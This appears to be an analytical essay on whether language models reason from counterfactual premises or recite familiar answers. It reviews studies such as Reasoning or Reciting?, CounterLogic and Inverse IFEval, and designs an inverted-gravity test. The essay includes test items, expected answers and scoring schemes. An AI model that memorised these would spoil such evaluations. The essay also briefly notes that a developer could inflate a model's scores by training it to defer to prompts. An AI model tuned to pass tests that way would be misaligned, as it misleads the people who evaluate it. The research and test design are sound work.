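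To test this, they used one of Hodel and West's shuffled alphabets, which begins x y l k w b f z t. They compared GPT-4 with a version that could write and run short programs. In one puzzle, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the question is what k w b f becomes. The program listed the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet and showed that the last letter's position had changed from 15 to 17. GPT-4 then replaced f with the letter two places later and correctly answered k w b t. They did not prompt it to use a program or to pay attention to positions.

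Without programs, GPT-4 solved 21.7 per cent of the puzzles. With them, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the people in the study, 99 of whom had puzzles with steps of one letter and 97 with steps of two. When Webb and colleagues told the version that could use programs not to use them, its accuracy fell to 22.5 per cent, so the improvement came from using programs. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step helped a little, but its accuracy was still well below people's. Webb and colleagues also asked it how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for distances of up to two places, and it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time.

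The comparison with people is limited by its sample size. Someone had to read each long answer, so the version with programs attempted only 120 puzzles, and finding no difference in a sample of that size does not prove that the two perform equally well. The details still support the explanation. In the preprint, Webb and colleagues describe ten puzzles in which a sequence had to be extended by a step of two. GPT-4 solved only one, which was also the only one in which it used a program to measure the step. A new shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same results, so the published puzzles had probably not leaked into its training data.

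The reply also exposes a weakness in Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check. They tested whether GPT-4 could say which letter comes next, and it could. They did not test whether it could tell how far apart two letters are, which a solver needs to know to discover the rule. A model can therefore pass the check and still lack a skill that the changed task requires. The human results do not remove this problem. They show that a shuffled alphabet is not much harder for people, who can run a finger along the list, but it may still be much harder for a language model.

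One could object that turning letters into numbers replaces an unfamiliar puzzle with a familiar one. Webb and colleagues accept this description but point out that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms. GPT-4 found the restatement on its own, which a stored answer would not explain.

Both sides can be partly right. GPT-4 presumably does better with the ordinary alphabet because it has learned each letter's position, so it does depend on default conditions. But it depends on them to find positions, not necessarily to recognize the analogy. The performance gap shows that some part of the task relied on default conditions. Finding out which part takes a further experiment, such as giving the model a tool for one part and seeing whether the gap closes.

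A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), found a gap that is harder to attribute to difficulty with counting. The puzzles are three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. In the original puzzles, from a 2023 study by Webb and colleagues, the blank is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random cell.

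| | Original grids | Blank moved | Digits replaced by symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 beat people on the original grids but fell far behind them when the blank moved, even though it could locate the blank in all nine positions of a test grid. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, so the models had not simply learned which digits go together. The drop may occur because language models learn to predict the next thing in a text, which is where a blank at the end of the grid falls. Filling a blank in the middle requires using cells that come after it. If so, the models relied on the puzzle's layout rather than its content.

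The follow-up also included harder letter-string problems, in which the second string differed from the first in up to three further ways, such as running backwards. With three differences, people solved 26.0 per cent of the problems and GPT-4 solved 19.5 per cent, and neither did much worse when letters were moved. A performance gap can appear only if the default version is easy enough for scores to drop from there.

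### Later tests and reasoning models

All the results discussed so far come from models not trained to reason at length. For current systems, it matters more whether such training removes the gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues compared o1-preview's performance on common and rare tasks, and their results suggest that this training can remove much of the gap, at least on easier tasks.

Disguised puzzles give a less favourable result. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) used two well-known logic puzzles, "Zebra" and "Einstein", whose solutions appear on many web pages. Each gives a list of clues, such as that the dog owner drinks coffee, and asks the solver to fill in a five-by-five grid. Beyer and Reed translated the clues into symbols and then back into English with new content. They either replaced one to five of the categories, for example drinks with hobbies, or kept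 the categories and replaced every item in them, for example yellow with azure. The deductions needed to solve the puzzles stayed the same.

This design satisfies the premises of the gap argument better than most of the tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. The procedure and number of steps stay the same, and there is no new rule to misunderstand. Beyer and Reed also tested the original puzzles with uniformly reworded clues, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the new content. However, the puzzles still follow the rules of the ordinary world, so they test whether a model can reason without familiar objects, not whether it can work under a changed rule.

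On the original Einstein puzzle, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the grid almost perfectly. When Beyer and Reed replaced all five categories, or every item within them, their scores fell close to 20 per cent, the score expected from random placement. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the experiment, still scored high with one or two categories replaced, but declined when more were replaced. It stayed clearly above chance when every item was replaced but the categories were kept. Training to reason seems to have reduced R1's dependence on the familiar puzzle but not eliminated it.

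The results on the Zebra puzzle were less clear. R1's scores trended downwards but moved up and down between versions. Most models also did worse on the wording found online than on the reworded clues, the opposite of what we would expect if they were recalling the exact text. Part of this may be chance, since there were only three versions for each kind of disguise. R1 dates from January 2025, and stronger reasoning models have since replaced it.

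*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and divides counterfactual reasoning into four stages. The model first identifies the relevant variables, then draws a diagram of what causes what, determines which variable the question changes, and works out the consequences. In one example, a student had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. The model is asked what the score would have been with tutoring, and it has to consider that tutoring could also change the hours of study. At each stage, the researchers supplied the correct results of the earlier ones, so that an early mistake could not cause a later failure.

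The 11 sets of questions included 6,000 sums in different number bases from *Reasoning or Reciting?*. The seven models tested included GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of them drew the diagrams well and identified what had changed, but had more trouble identifying variables that were implicit in the text and working out the consequences of the change.

This last stage is scored by F1, which combines the share of expected elements that a model gives with the share of its elements that are correct. On the number-base questions, GPT-5 scored 82.7 for the final outcome, o4-mini 80.9, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4 and Llama 4 Scout 52.4. So these models could notice a changed condition and still fail to work out its consequences, which is a reason not to treat passing a comprehension check as proof that a model can do the rest of the task.

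The scores do not measure the performance gap, because Yang and colleagues do not report matching scores for the same sums in base 10. The scores are also not comparable with GPT-4's 38.6 per cent in base 9, which is plain accuracy on a different kind of prompt.

Some of the other questions also have debatable answers. In one, a marathon runner collapses, and the expected link between the run and the collapse is dehydration. One prompting method led models to answer "overexertion" or "lack of training", which the researchers count as overthinking, though a person might well give the same answers. Sums and chess openings have one right answer, but advice about everyday errands is often more like the marathon question.

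## When a stated premise contradicts what the model has learned

A model that fails when a prompt changes a fact about the world may still be able to reason. It may be reasoning from the facts it learned in training because the premise in the prompt did not override them. Its advice would then look memorized, but the remedy would be to get the model to use the premise, which may be easier than teaching it to reason.

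### Three errors with a premise

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to ignore one fact it has learned, that Paris is in France, but still use another, that the tower is in Paris.

A model can ignore the premise, apply it too widely, or accept it and then reason badly. Asking a second question, about a city the premise doesn't affect, helps distinguish these errors.

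| | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Where is Lyon? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Italy | France |
| Ignores the premise | France | France |
| Applies it too widely | Italy | Italy |
| Accepts it but reasons badly | Unpredictable | Usually France |

The tower question alone cannot detect a model that applies the premise too widely, just as the car-wash question alone cannot detect a model that always answers "drive". A comprehension check is not enough either, since a model can pass it and still revert to ordinary facts.

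A right answer does not prove that the model reasoned from the premise. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2022) gives the example "if cats were vegetarian", which should lead a model to expect cats to eat carrots and not fish. But the word "vegetarian" suggests carrots by itself. In a fuller 2023 version of *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger found that five early models could consistently override real-world knowledge in such sentences, but for most of the models, simple word associations seemed to explain the effect.

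### Belief bias in people

People also find it hard to reason from premises they know to be false. Psychologists study this with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so people's beliefs about the conclusion should not affect whether they judge the syllogism valid.

In practice, an argument's content affects whether people accept it. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives two arguments with the same invalid form. The first says that all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. Many people call this valid. The second replaces "write essays" with "are professors", and far fewer people accept its conclusion that some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid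 because the readers in the second premise may not include any students.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Lampinen and colleagues recount a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and others, in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable. People also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

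Young children have particular trouble with false premises. A child who is told that all milk is blue and then asked about the milk in a certain jug may answer "white". In *Reality or Fantasy* (1988), Dias and Harris ran three experiments with problems of this kind. They expected toys to help children take in the premises. Children reasoned significantly better when the experimenter presented the problem as make-believe, and this helped more than seeing the toys.

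Children accepted premises they knew to be false after cues as slight as a make-believe tone of voice, a story set on another planet or an instruction to picture the scene, according to the review *A plausible role of imagination in pretend play*. Richards and Sanderson, in *The Role of Imagination in Facilitating Deductive Reasoning*, tried similar cues on 84 children aged two to four. With the cues, the two- and three-year-olds reasoned from false premises about as well as the four-year-olds. *Until When Do I Need to Use Imagination?* reports that children need the make-believe setting between the ages of about five and nine, and start to manage without it at about ten.

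The problems required the same logic with and without make-believe, so the children who failed without it could probably follow the logic. They seem to have treated the premise as a mistaken claim about the real world, and the make-believe cue signaled that it was a rule of the game. A prompt that begins "Imagine a planet where" gives a language model a similar cue, although these experiments cannot show that models respond to it as children do.

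### Content effects in earlier language models

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether language models show the same bias. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have seen the answers, and gave them to five models and several hundred people. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are now long out of date.

The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" with one of two endings. The logical ending was that seas are smaller than puddles, and the believable one was that seas are bigger than puddles. People and models mostly chose the logical ending, and whether that ending was believable made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

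Syllogisms were harder, and belief clearly affected how people and models judged them. Both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed from the premises.

The third task was the Wason selection task. The solver sees four cards, such as D, F, 3 and 7, and is given the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The solver must choose the cards that could disprove the rule, here D and 7. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that drinkers of alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. In the study's own version, people scored close to chance overall. Only the slowest 15 per cent beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The models were more accurate than people, and most also did significantly better on realistic rules.

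So belief mattered least where the logic was easy. Similarly, when a model decoded shift ciphers unreliably, it tended to choose the most common text. A model that is unsure whether a conclusion follows may likewise rely on whether the conclusion is true. If so, models fail to accept premises partly because their reasoning is weak.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias. Models may copy the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text. Or they may learn, as people do, that relying on what is true usually gives the right answer, since most arguments they encounter are about the real world. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

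### CounterLogic and the flying pigs

A benchmark called CounterLogic tests belief bias in newer models. *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals* (Kumaraguru, 2026) illustrates this bias with the argument that if all pigs are animals and all animals are birds, then all pigs are birds. The argument is valid, but a model that has learned that pigs are not birds may reject it.

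In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) built 1,800 problems from sets of nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, using nine forms of argument. Half the arguments were valid, and half had believable conclusions. They gave these problems and five existing problem sets to 11 models and told them to ignore whether the premises were true.

On valid arguments, the models averaged 72 per cent accuracy when the conclusion was believable and 58 per cent when it was not. One small model was told that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. Asked whether any cars are not vehicles, it answered "no". With "cars" and "vehicles" swapped, it answered "yes". The correct answer is "yes" both times, because the second premise means the first half of the conditional must be false.

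The gap varied widely between the sets that make up the average. It was 27 points on Hierarchical Syllogisms but only about 4 on CounterLogic itself (averaging the published scores). Only these two sets have fixed labels for whether a conclusion is believable. For the other four, Joishy and colleagues asked the models to judge believability, and in one of those sets the unbelievable cases outnumbered the believable ones by about 15 to 1. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, had gaps of 4 points or less on both fixed-label sets.

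The 14-point figure also covers only valid arguments, for which the right answer is always that the conclusion follows. Disbelief pushes a model towards the wrong answer there, but on an invalid argument with an absurd conclusion it would push towards the right one. Joishy and colleagues therefore also measure the bias directly:

bias = P(yes | believable conclusion) − P(yes | unbelievable conclusion).

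A model that judges only the logic scores zero if valid arguments are equally common in both groups, as they are in CounterLogic. Most of the measured scores were positive.

One comparison bears directly on whether the models lack logic or fail to set their beliefs aside. The researchers replaced the nouns in some syllogisms with random strings of letters, so the models had no beliefs about the content. Accuracy was highest with believable content, lower with random strings and lowest with unbelievable content. If the models merely lacked logic, unbelievable content should have reduced accuracy no more than random strings did. The larger drop suggests that the models' knowledge interfered. But the models also did worse with random strings than with believable content, so some of their success on ordinary arguments came from knowing the answer.

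Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap. The form of the argument mattered more, and the gap exceeded 30 points on two forms that involve negation. One of them is "p or q; not p; therefore q".

Joishy and colleagues propose a remedy called Flag & Reason. They first ask the model whether the conclusion is true in the real world, then ask in a second prompt whether it follows from the premises. This cut the average gap from 14 to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Asking both questions in one prompt brought no gain. The researchers conclude that the models can do the logic but fail to suppress what they have learned, and that answering the factual question first helps them keep that knowledge separate from the logic.

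The first question may instead raise scores by making models more likely to answer "yes" to the second. The largest gains came on Hierarchical Syllogisms, where GPT-4o's accuracy on unbelievable conclusions rose from 76.1 to 99.8 per cent. That set seems to have included no invalid arguments, because its overall baseline scores equal the averages for valid arguments alone. If so, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. On CounterLogic, where half the arguments are invalid, average accuracy rose by more than 5 points on valid arguments but by only about 1 point overall, so the models must have become slightly worse at rejecting invalid ones. The accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions hardly changed there.

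### Four kinds of premise

In the arguments about pigs and birds, the model is told to reason from the premises alone. Giving advice about a changed world is harder, because the model also has to use everything it knows that the change doesn't affect. Yamin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could do both by giving it a premise about cause and effect, followed by a yes-or-no question. The table shows its approximate accuracy when it reasoned step by step, before and after further training on 160 worked examples. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

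| The premise | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | Over 95% | Near 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 80% | 85% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | 50% | 75% |
| Is irrelevant to the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain lead to flooding? | 75% | 90% |

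Yamin and colleagues identify two failure modes. In context-ignoring, the model answers from stored knowledge despite the premise. In context-overfitting, it lets the premise change answers that should stay the same. These are the first two errors in the Paris example, and the irrelevant premises in the last row test for context-overfitting.

GPT-4o scored 50 per cent on contradictory premises, but it may still have used some of them. A model that always ignored them would be wrong on every question whose answer the premise reverses, and could score well below 50. Yamin and colleagues describe GPT-4o's answers as moving between facts it had learned and facts stated in the prompt. Some of the questions are also debatable. Even if rain did make deserts expand, someone could reasonably object that too much rain is bad for cacti. A premise rarely settles which other facts should change with it,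 so an unexpected answer may reflect a different choice about which facts to keep fixed.

To find out why training helped only partly, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on invented facts until it could combine two of them with more than 99 per cent accuracy. They then trained it further on questions that began with a false premise, which changed the answer in some cases and made no difference in others. The model quickly learned to follow relevant premises but remained poor at ignoring irrelevant ones, even though the examples were balanced. It had learned a new shortcut of letting the premise override its knowledge every time.

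The unfamiliar format was not the cause, because the model learned to disregard premises almost perfectly when every training premise was irrelevant. Including false premises in the original training worked better. The model then handled both kinds of question well, but it learned ordinary facts more slowly. So a developer could make a model look much better on questions about strange worlds by training it to defer to the prompt, and a test made only of relevant premises would not reveal the side effect.

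### Soccer with inverted rules

The penalty shoot-outs in *Absurd World*, published in May 2026, require only counting, so they mainly test whether a model applies a stated rule. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner. In one version, a miss scores the point. In others, the lower total wins or the teams shoot a net at a ball. Albright and colleagues gave 14 models 100 games under each set of rules.

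The two reasoning models, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 and Nemotron Ultra, got every game right under every set of rules. The other 12 models averaged about 89 per cent when misses scored, down from about 96 per cent under the ordinary rules. The drop was smaller when the lower total won, although that rule also reverses the winner. All 14 models are old, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

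The design makes it possible to estimate how often the models ignored the rule. A model that always counted hits would name the wrong winner in every game except ties. Each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, so the probability of a tie is

252 / 1,024 ≈ 0.25.

Such a model would therefore score about 25 per cent when misses count. If ignoring the rule caused the whole 7-point drop, the 12 models ignored it in only about 9 per cent of games. Gemma 2 27B's score fell from 81 to 48 per cent, which accounts for about two-fifths of the drop.

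The errors may have other causes. Albright and colleagues found that models tended to be less certain when they were wrong, but they concede that this does not establish a bias towards real-world rules, since the models could be wrong by chance. Sorting the wrong answers by the team they name would help, because a model that applied the ordinary rules would name the team with more hits.

The study also reports that adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered average scores from 94.6 to 81.8 per cent. This is weak evidence that examples interfere with unfamiliar rules, because scores fell by a similar amount under the ordinary rules, and the new questions, like the examples, came from the half of the games that models had found hardest.

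### Instructions that oppose trained habits

A prompt can conflict with a model's habits as well as with facts it has learned. Developers train assistants on example answers that are correct, well laid out and free of spelling mistakes. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains instructions that ask for the opposite, such as an answer with three typing errors or code without comments. It has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese.

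Two of the types require opposite responses to an error in the prompt. In "counterfactual answering", the model must accept a false text. For example, one passage states that H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the model must name the author using only the passage. "Question correction" requires the model to object to a mistake. One problem asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The table gives scores on the English questions.

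| Model | Counterfactual answering | Question correction |
|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning setting | 82.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus with reasoning | 85.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 68.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 51.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 72.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 45.7 | 27.0 |

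All these models were better at accepting a false text than at rejecting a faulty question. The reasoning versions of the two Qwen models accepted false texts more often than the standard versions but corrected faulty questions less often. The pattern was the same for the Chinese questions. Reasoning may have made these models follow the prompt more closely without making them better at judging when to follow it. This evidence is limited because the versions also differ in their training and the English set has only 45 faulty questions.

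On a problem about a cup of water, Claude 4 Opus correctly calculated that the empty cup weighs 75 grams and found that this was not among the options. It then chose 45 grams as a reasonable middle value, favoring the list of options over its own correct result.

The researchers also had five models answer each question 32 times and kept each model's best answer. Four of the five then scored close to 90 or above. This suggests the models could usually produce the right response, though picking the best of 32 answers makes any model look better than it would in ordinary use.

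The "counterfactual answering" scores should be interpreted with some caution because the category mixes different kinds of tasks. One of its published examples tells the model to add the letter b to the end of every word, which tests careful execution more than acceptance of a false premise.

### Missing reasoning or misplaced trust

The studies partly support the rival reading. Unbelievable content hurt performance more than nonsense did, and Claude abandoned a correct calculation because none of the options in the prompt matched it. In both cases the model had relevant ability but relied on the wrong source. But the effect of belief was smallest on easy inferences and largest on some arguments with negation, which suggests that models rely on belief most when their reasoning is weak. Flag & Reason's gains were also less clear on invalid arguments than on valid ones, which makes it weaker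 evidence for the rival reading.

Distrusting a premise is often right. If a user writes that bleach is safe to drink and asks how much to take, a good assistant rejects the premise. The same applies when a search result contains an error or a customer misremembers a policy. A model has to judge whether the writer means the premise as a supposition or simply has the facts wrong. Let p be the probability that the writer means it as a supposition. Following the premise is the better choice when

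p × (cost of ignoring a real supposition) > (1 − p) × (cost of following a mistake).

If following a mistaken premise is as bad as ignoring a deliberate one, the model should follow any premise that is more likely than not to be deliberate. If following a mistake is nine times as bad, p, the probability that the premise is deliberate, has to exceed 0.9. This could explain the results of the make-believe experiments, since mentioning another planet raises p without changing the logic.

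On this account, a model that gives ordinary advice after a passing remark about strange gravity may have reasonably taken the remark for a joke or an error. That response is much harder to defend when the user says plainly that the answer must hold in the strange world. A fair test should therefore state the premise as a supposition and include questions whose answers the premise doesn't change. It should also be scored alongside questions that contain real mistakes, such as the impossible requests in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, where the models' usual error was to go along with the user.

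## The inverted-gravity prompt worked through

A tester can build a fair question out of inverted gravity only after deciding what the phrase means and which wrong answers would count as recital. Searches of the research literature found no study that asked language models hidden-constraint questions under inverted gravity, so the following design is an illustration. Its scores follow from how each imagined answerer works, not from measurements.

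### Fixing the world

"Gravity is inverted" can mean several things. Suppose someone asks how to cross an open yard. If gravity has reversed only for people, as it has for the heroine of *Patema Inverted*, a rail or a rope is enough. If it has reversed for everything near the ground, the air falls into the sky too, and the person needs something to breathe. If all masses now repel one another, the ground itself soon breaks apart. A model that warns of suffocation may have reasoned well about the second case, but a grader who expected a rope would mark the answer wrong.

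A sealed room removes most of the ambiguity. The prompt could begin:

> Imagine a sealed room in which gravity pulls everything, including the air, towards the ceiling. An unsupported object accelerates towards the ceiling at 9.8 m/s². Nothing else about the physical world is different. People and loose objects have already settled on the ceiling, and the fixtures are where the builders put them. Answer for this room.

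The walls keep the air in. Gravity has its ordinary strength, and only its direction has changed. A phone that slips from a hand 1.2 metres from the ceiling hits it half a second later, just as it would hit the floor under normal gravity. If the prompt left out that people have already settled, a model might reasonably describe the injuries of someone who has just fallen three metres. The prompt's last sentence makes clear that the premise is a supposition and not a mistake.

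Words for direction need the same care. To people standing on the ceiling, "up" could mean towards the floor, so it is safer to name the floor and the ceiling. Asking where a dropped key lands can then show whether the model has understood the change in gravity.

### Gravity as background and gravity as premise

A prompt can invert gravity without changing the answer to a familiar question. For example, it might describe a covered street where the residents, houses, shops and cars all rest on the ceiling. A resident wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres along the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is still to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. A model can ignore the gravity and answer correctly, while a model that follows the rule "short trips are walked" still gets it wrong.

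This version tests whether the model uses the same shortcut in an unfamiliar setting. If it also recommends walking on the ceiling street, memorised phrasing becomes a less likely explanation, since few texts describe such a street. Fitting new tyres would be a better errand than washing a car, because newer models may have learned the answer to the viral car-wash question.

The gravity premise can also change the answer. In an ordinary room, an open cup holds water with its mouth towards the ceiling, but in the inverted room the water would fall out, so a model that ignores the premise and gives the stock answer would be wrong.

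A result from one kind of question can't replace a result from the other. If the model advises driving along the ceiling street, that isn't evidence that it applied the inverted gravity. Nor does a correct answer about the cup show that the model would be unaffected by a misleading cue such as a short distance, because the cup question contains no such cue.

### The cup in four cells

Someone in the inverted room has an open cup of water and wants to carry it to a friend without losing any. Should the mouth of the cup face the ceiling or the floor? The water stays in only if the closed end is on the ceiling side, so the mouth has to face the floor. The prompt doesn't state that condition, so the model has to infer it from the goal and the direction of gravity.

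To catch a model that always answers "the floor", the test needs a paired question in which the person wants to empty the cup. Both questions also need a version set in an ordinary room.

| | Keep the water | Pour it out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room | Mouth towards the ceiling | Mouth towards the floor |
| Inverted room | Mouth towards the floor | Mouth towards the ceiling |

Each room gets its own score:

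score = P(correct for keep) + P(correct for pour) − 1.

Because the two goals need opposite directions, this is the same quantity as selectivity. A model that reasons from the premise is right in all four cells and scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in each room. A model that recites ordinary advice also scores 1 in the ordinary room, but in the inverted room it is wrong about both goals and scores 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A model that always gives the same direction is right about one goal and wrong about the other, so it scores 0 in both rooms. Random guessing also averages 0.

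The negative score is useful because confusion is unlikely to produce it. A model that can't interpret the strange room will tend to guess and score near 0. To score near −1, it has to follow the ordinary rule consistently.

Real models would probably fall in between. Suppose a model applies the premise correctly in a share q of its answers and reverts to ordinary advice in the rest. Its score in the inverted room is then

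q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1.

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time for each goal scores 0.6. A score of 0 could come from guessing, always giving one direction, or applying the premise half the time. If the model always gives one direction, one cell is near 1 and the other near 0. The cells don't distinguish guessing from applying the premise half the time, but the model's written working may show which facts it used.

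With 20 answers to each question, a model that guesses could easily score anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, but with 100 answers to each, that range shrinks to about −0.14 to 0.14. Repeating one question shows only how the model handles cups, so a proper test would also include other open containers, such as a bucket of sand or a tray of screws.

### A lid and a balloon

A model could score 1 in both rooms by learning that everything is backwards in an inverted world. To catch this, the test needs a question whose answer must not change, such as how to unscrew a jar. A person looking straight at an ordinary lid turns it anticlockwise to remove it and clockwise to tighten it, and gravity has no effect on the thread. A model that reverses every answer gets both directions wrong in the inverted room. The question must specify that the person is looking straight at the lid, because the directions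 swap when it is seen from the other side.

Predicting how a helium balloon moves in the inverted room takes two steps of reasoning. When someone lets go of the balloon, it drifts to the floor. Gravity pulls the air towards the ceiling, so the air pressure is slightly higher there. In a room 2.4 metres high, the difference is about 28 pascals, or 0.03 per cent of normal air pressure. This difference pushes the balloon towards the floor with a force greater than the balloon's weight, because helium is much lighter than air. A model that stops after the first step, that things now fall towards the ceiling, will wrongly predict that the balloon does too.

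The balloon question is fair only because the prompt mentions the air. If the prompt stated only that unsupported objects accelerate towards the ceiling, a model could reasonably treat a floating balloon as unsupported. Pairing the balloon with a steel ball, which does fall to the ceiling, lets the balloon question be scored in the same way as the cup question.

The table shows how different ways of answering would score in the inverted room. All of them would score 1 in the ordinary room except the last, which would score 0 in both rooms.

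| How the model answers | Cup | Lid | Balloon and steel ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons from the premise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recites ordinary answers | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reverses every answer | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Changes the direction of falling but forgets the air | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the same option, or guesses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Turning the room upside down

The design's main weakness is that an inverted room is just an ordinary room upside down. A film crew could shoot it by building the set with the furniture on the ceiling and turning the camera over.

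The equations show the same thing. Let z be an object's height above the floor in a room of height h. In the ordinary room a falling object has an acceleration of −g, and in the inverted room it has +g. Now measure its distance from the ceiling instead:

z′ = h − z.

In the inverted room, z′ accelerates at −g, which is the ordinary law of falling. Pressure, friction and the strength of materials do not depend on which surface we call the floor, so everything else carries over.

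A model can therefore get the cup right by taking the stock answer and swapping "up" with "down" and "ceiling" with "floor". The same swap correctly puts the balloon on the floor, and it doesn't change the answer about the lid because "anticlockwise" contains none of the swapped words. All three answers are then correct without the model reasoning about water, air or threads. A perfect score shows that the model didn't simply repeat the stock answers, but it doesn't show that the model inferred the constraint.

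A person could legitimately use the same trick by picturing the room upside down, solving the familiar problem and translating the answer back. Webb and colleagues defended GPT-4's use of numbered letters on similar grounds, arguing that people also solve new problems by restating them. The difference is whether the solver inverts the whole situation or only changes a few words in a memorised answer, and answers to the cup question don't show which one happened.

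Li and colleagues found in *Counterfactual reasoning* that word associations strongly influenced even GPT-3, the only model in the study that picked up the finer wording separating a supposition from a fact. This gives some reason to worry about the words in the inverted-gravity prompt. The models were also better at setting a fact aside when they knew it well, possibly because text that often repeats a fact also often imagines its opposite, which gives the model more examples to memorise. That things fall is a very familiar fact, and stories about things falling upwards are not rare. Current models may not share the weakness, but test designers shouldn't assume that they don't.

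A better item has a stock answer that stays wrong after the swap. Fixtures are useful because they do not move when gravity reverses.

| Question | Ordinary room | Inverted room | Stock answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is a lamp that is attached to the ceiling by a one-metre cord? | A metre below the ceiling | Lying on the ceiling | A metre above the floor |
| The ceiling is four metres from the floor. Does a person need a ladder to change the ceiling bulb? | Yes | No | Yes |
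| Does the same person need a ladder to reach a socket beside the floor? | No | Yes | No |
| Where does water from a wall-mounted tap end up? | In the basin | On the ceiling | In the basin |

The bulb and socket naturally go together, and they resemble the car-wash question more closely than the cup does. The hidden constraint is that the person must be able to reach the object from where they stand. The bulb question doesn't mention standing, and a ceiling bulb strongly suggests a ladder.

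A solver can still picture these rooms upside down, with the bulb in the floor at the person's feet and the basin hanging overhead, its bowl facing down. The physics is then ordinary, but few people have written about such rooms, so the model has to work out the answer anyway.

A prompt can also describe a world that can't be made ordinary by rotating it. Suppose that gravity pulls steel towards the ceiling and everything else towards the floor, and someone wants to carry steel bolts and wooden pegs in one open box. The bolts fall out if the opening faces the ceiling, and the pegs fall out if it faces the floor. The person has to put a lid on the box or carry it on its side, with the pegs resting on one wall and the bolts against the opposite one. A model can't get either answer by swapping words. However, this world is harder to reason about than the inverted room, so a failure would be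 weaker evidence that the model had relied on recall.

### Whether a strange prompt invites extra care

A model may put more effort into a question about people living on a ceiling than into the car-wash question, because the first is obviously a puzzle. If it gets the ceiling question right and the car-wash question wrong, the extra effort might explain the difference, rather than anything familiar in the car-wash question.

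A correct answer would still show some ability, because extra care can't supply an inference that a model is unable to make. But it wouldn't explain why the model doesn't use that ability on ordinary errands. The objection is weaker when a model fails. If the model holds the cup with its mouth towards the ceiling even though the prompt is plainly a puzzle, too little warning is unlikely to explain the mistake.

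A tester could use the ceiling street to measure the effect, because its strangeness doesn't change the answer. The tester could give a model the tyre errand in an ordinary street, on the ceiling street, and in an ordinary street with a warning that the question may contain a catch. If the ceiling street and the warning improve the answers equally, extra care is probably enough to explain the improvement. If only the ceiling street helps, the loss of familiar scenery may itself improve the answers. If neither helps, extra care becomes a less plausible explanation for good answers about the cup.

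Each version also needs a paired prompt for which walking is fine, such as an errand to collect a receipt from the tyre shop, in case the model becomes more cautious and recommends the car for everything. This problem affects comparisons between the cup, the lid and the balloon less, because all three share the same strange opening.

A model may not stick to a supposition even when it is obvious. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave six leading models 220 open-ended questions about changed worlds, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers on whether their causal steps were coherent and whether they covered what the question required. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100.

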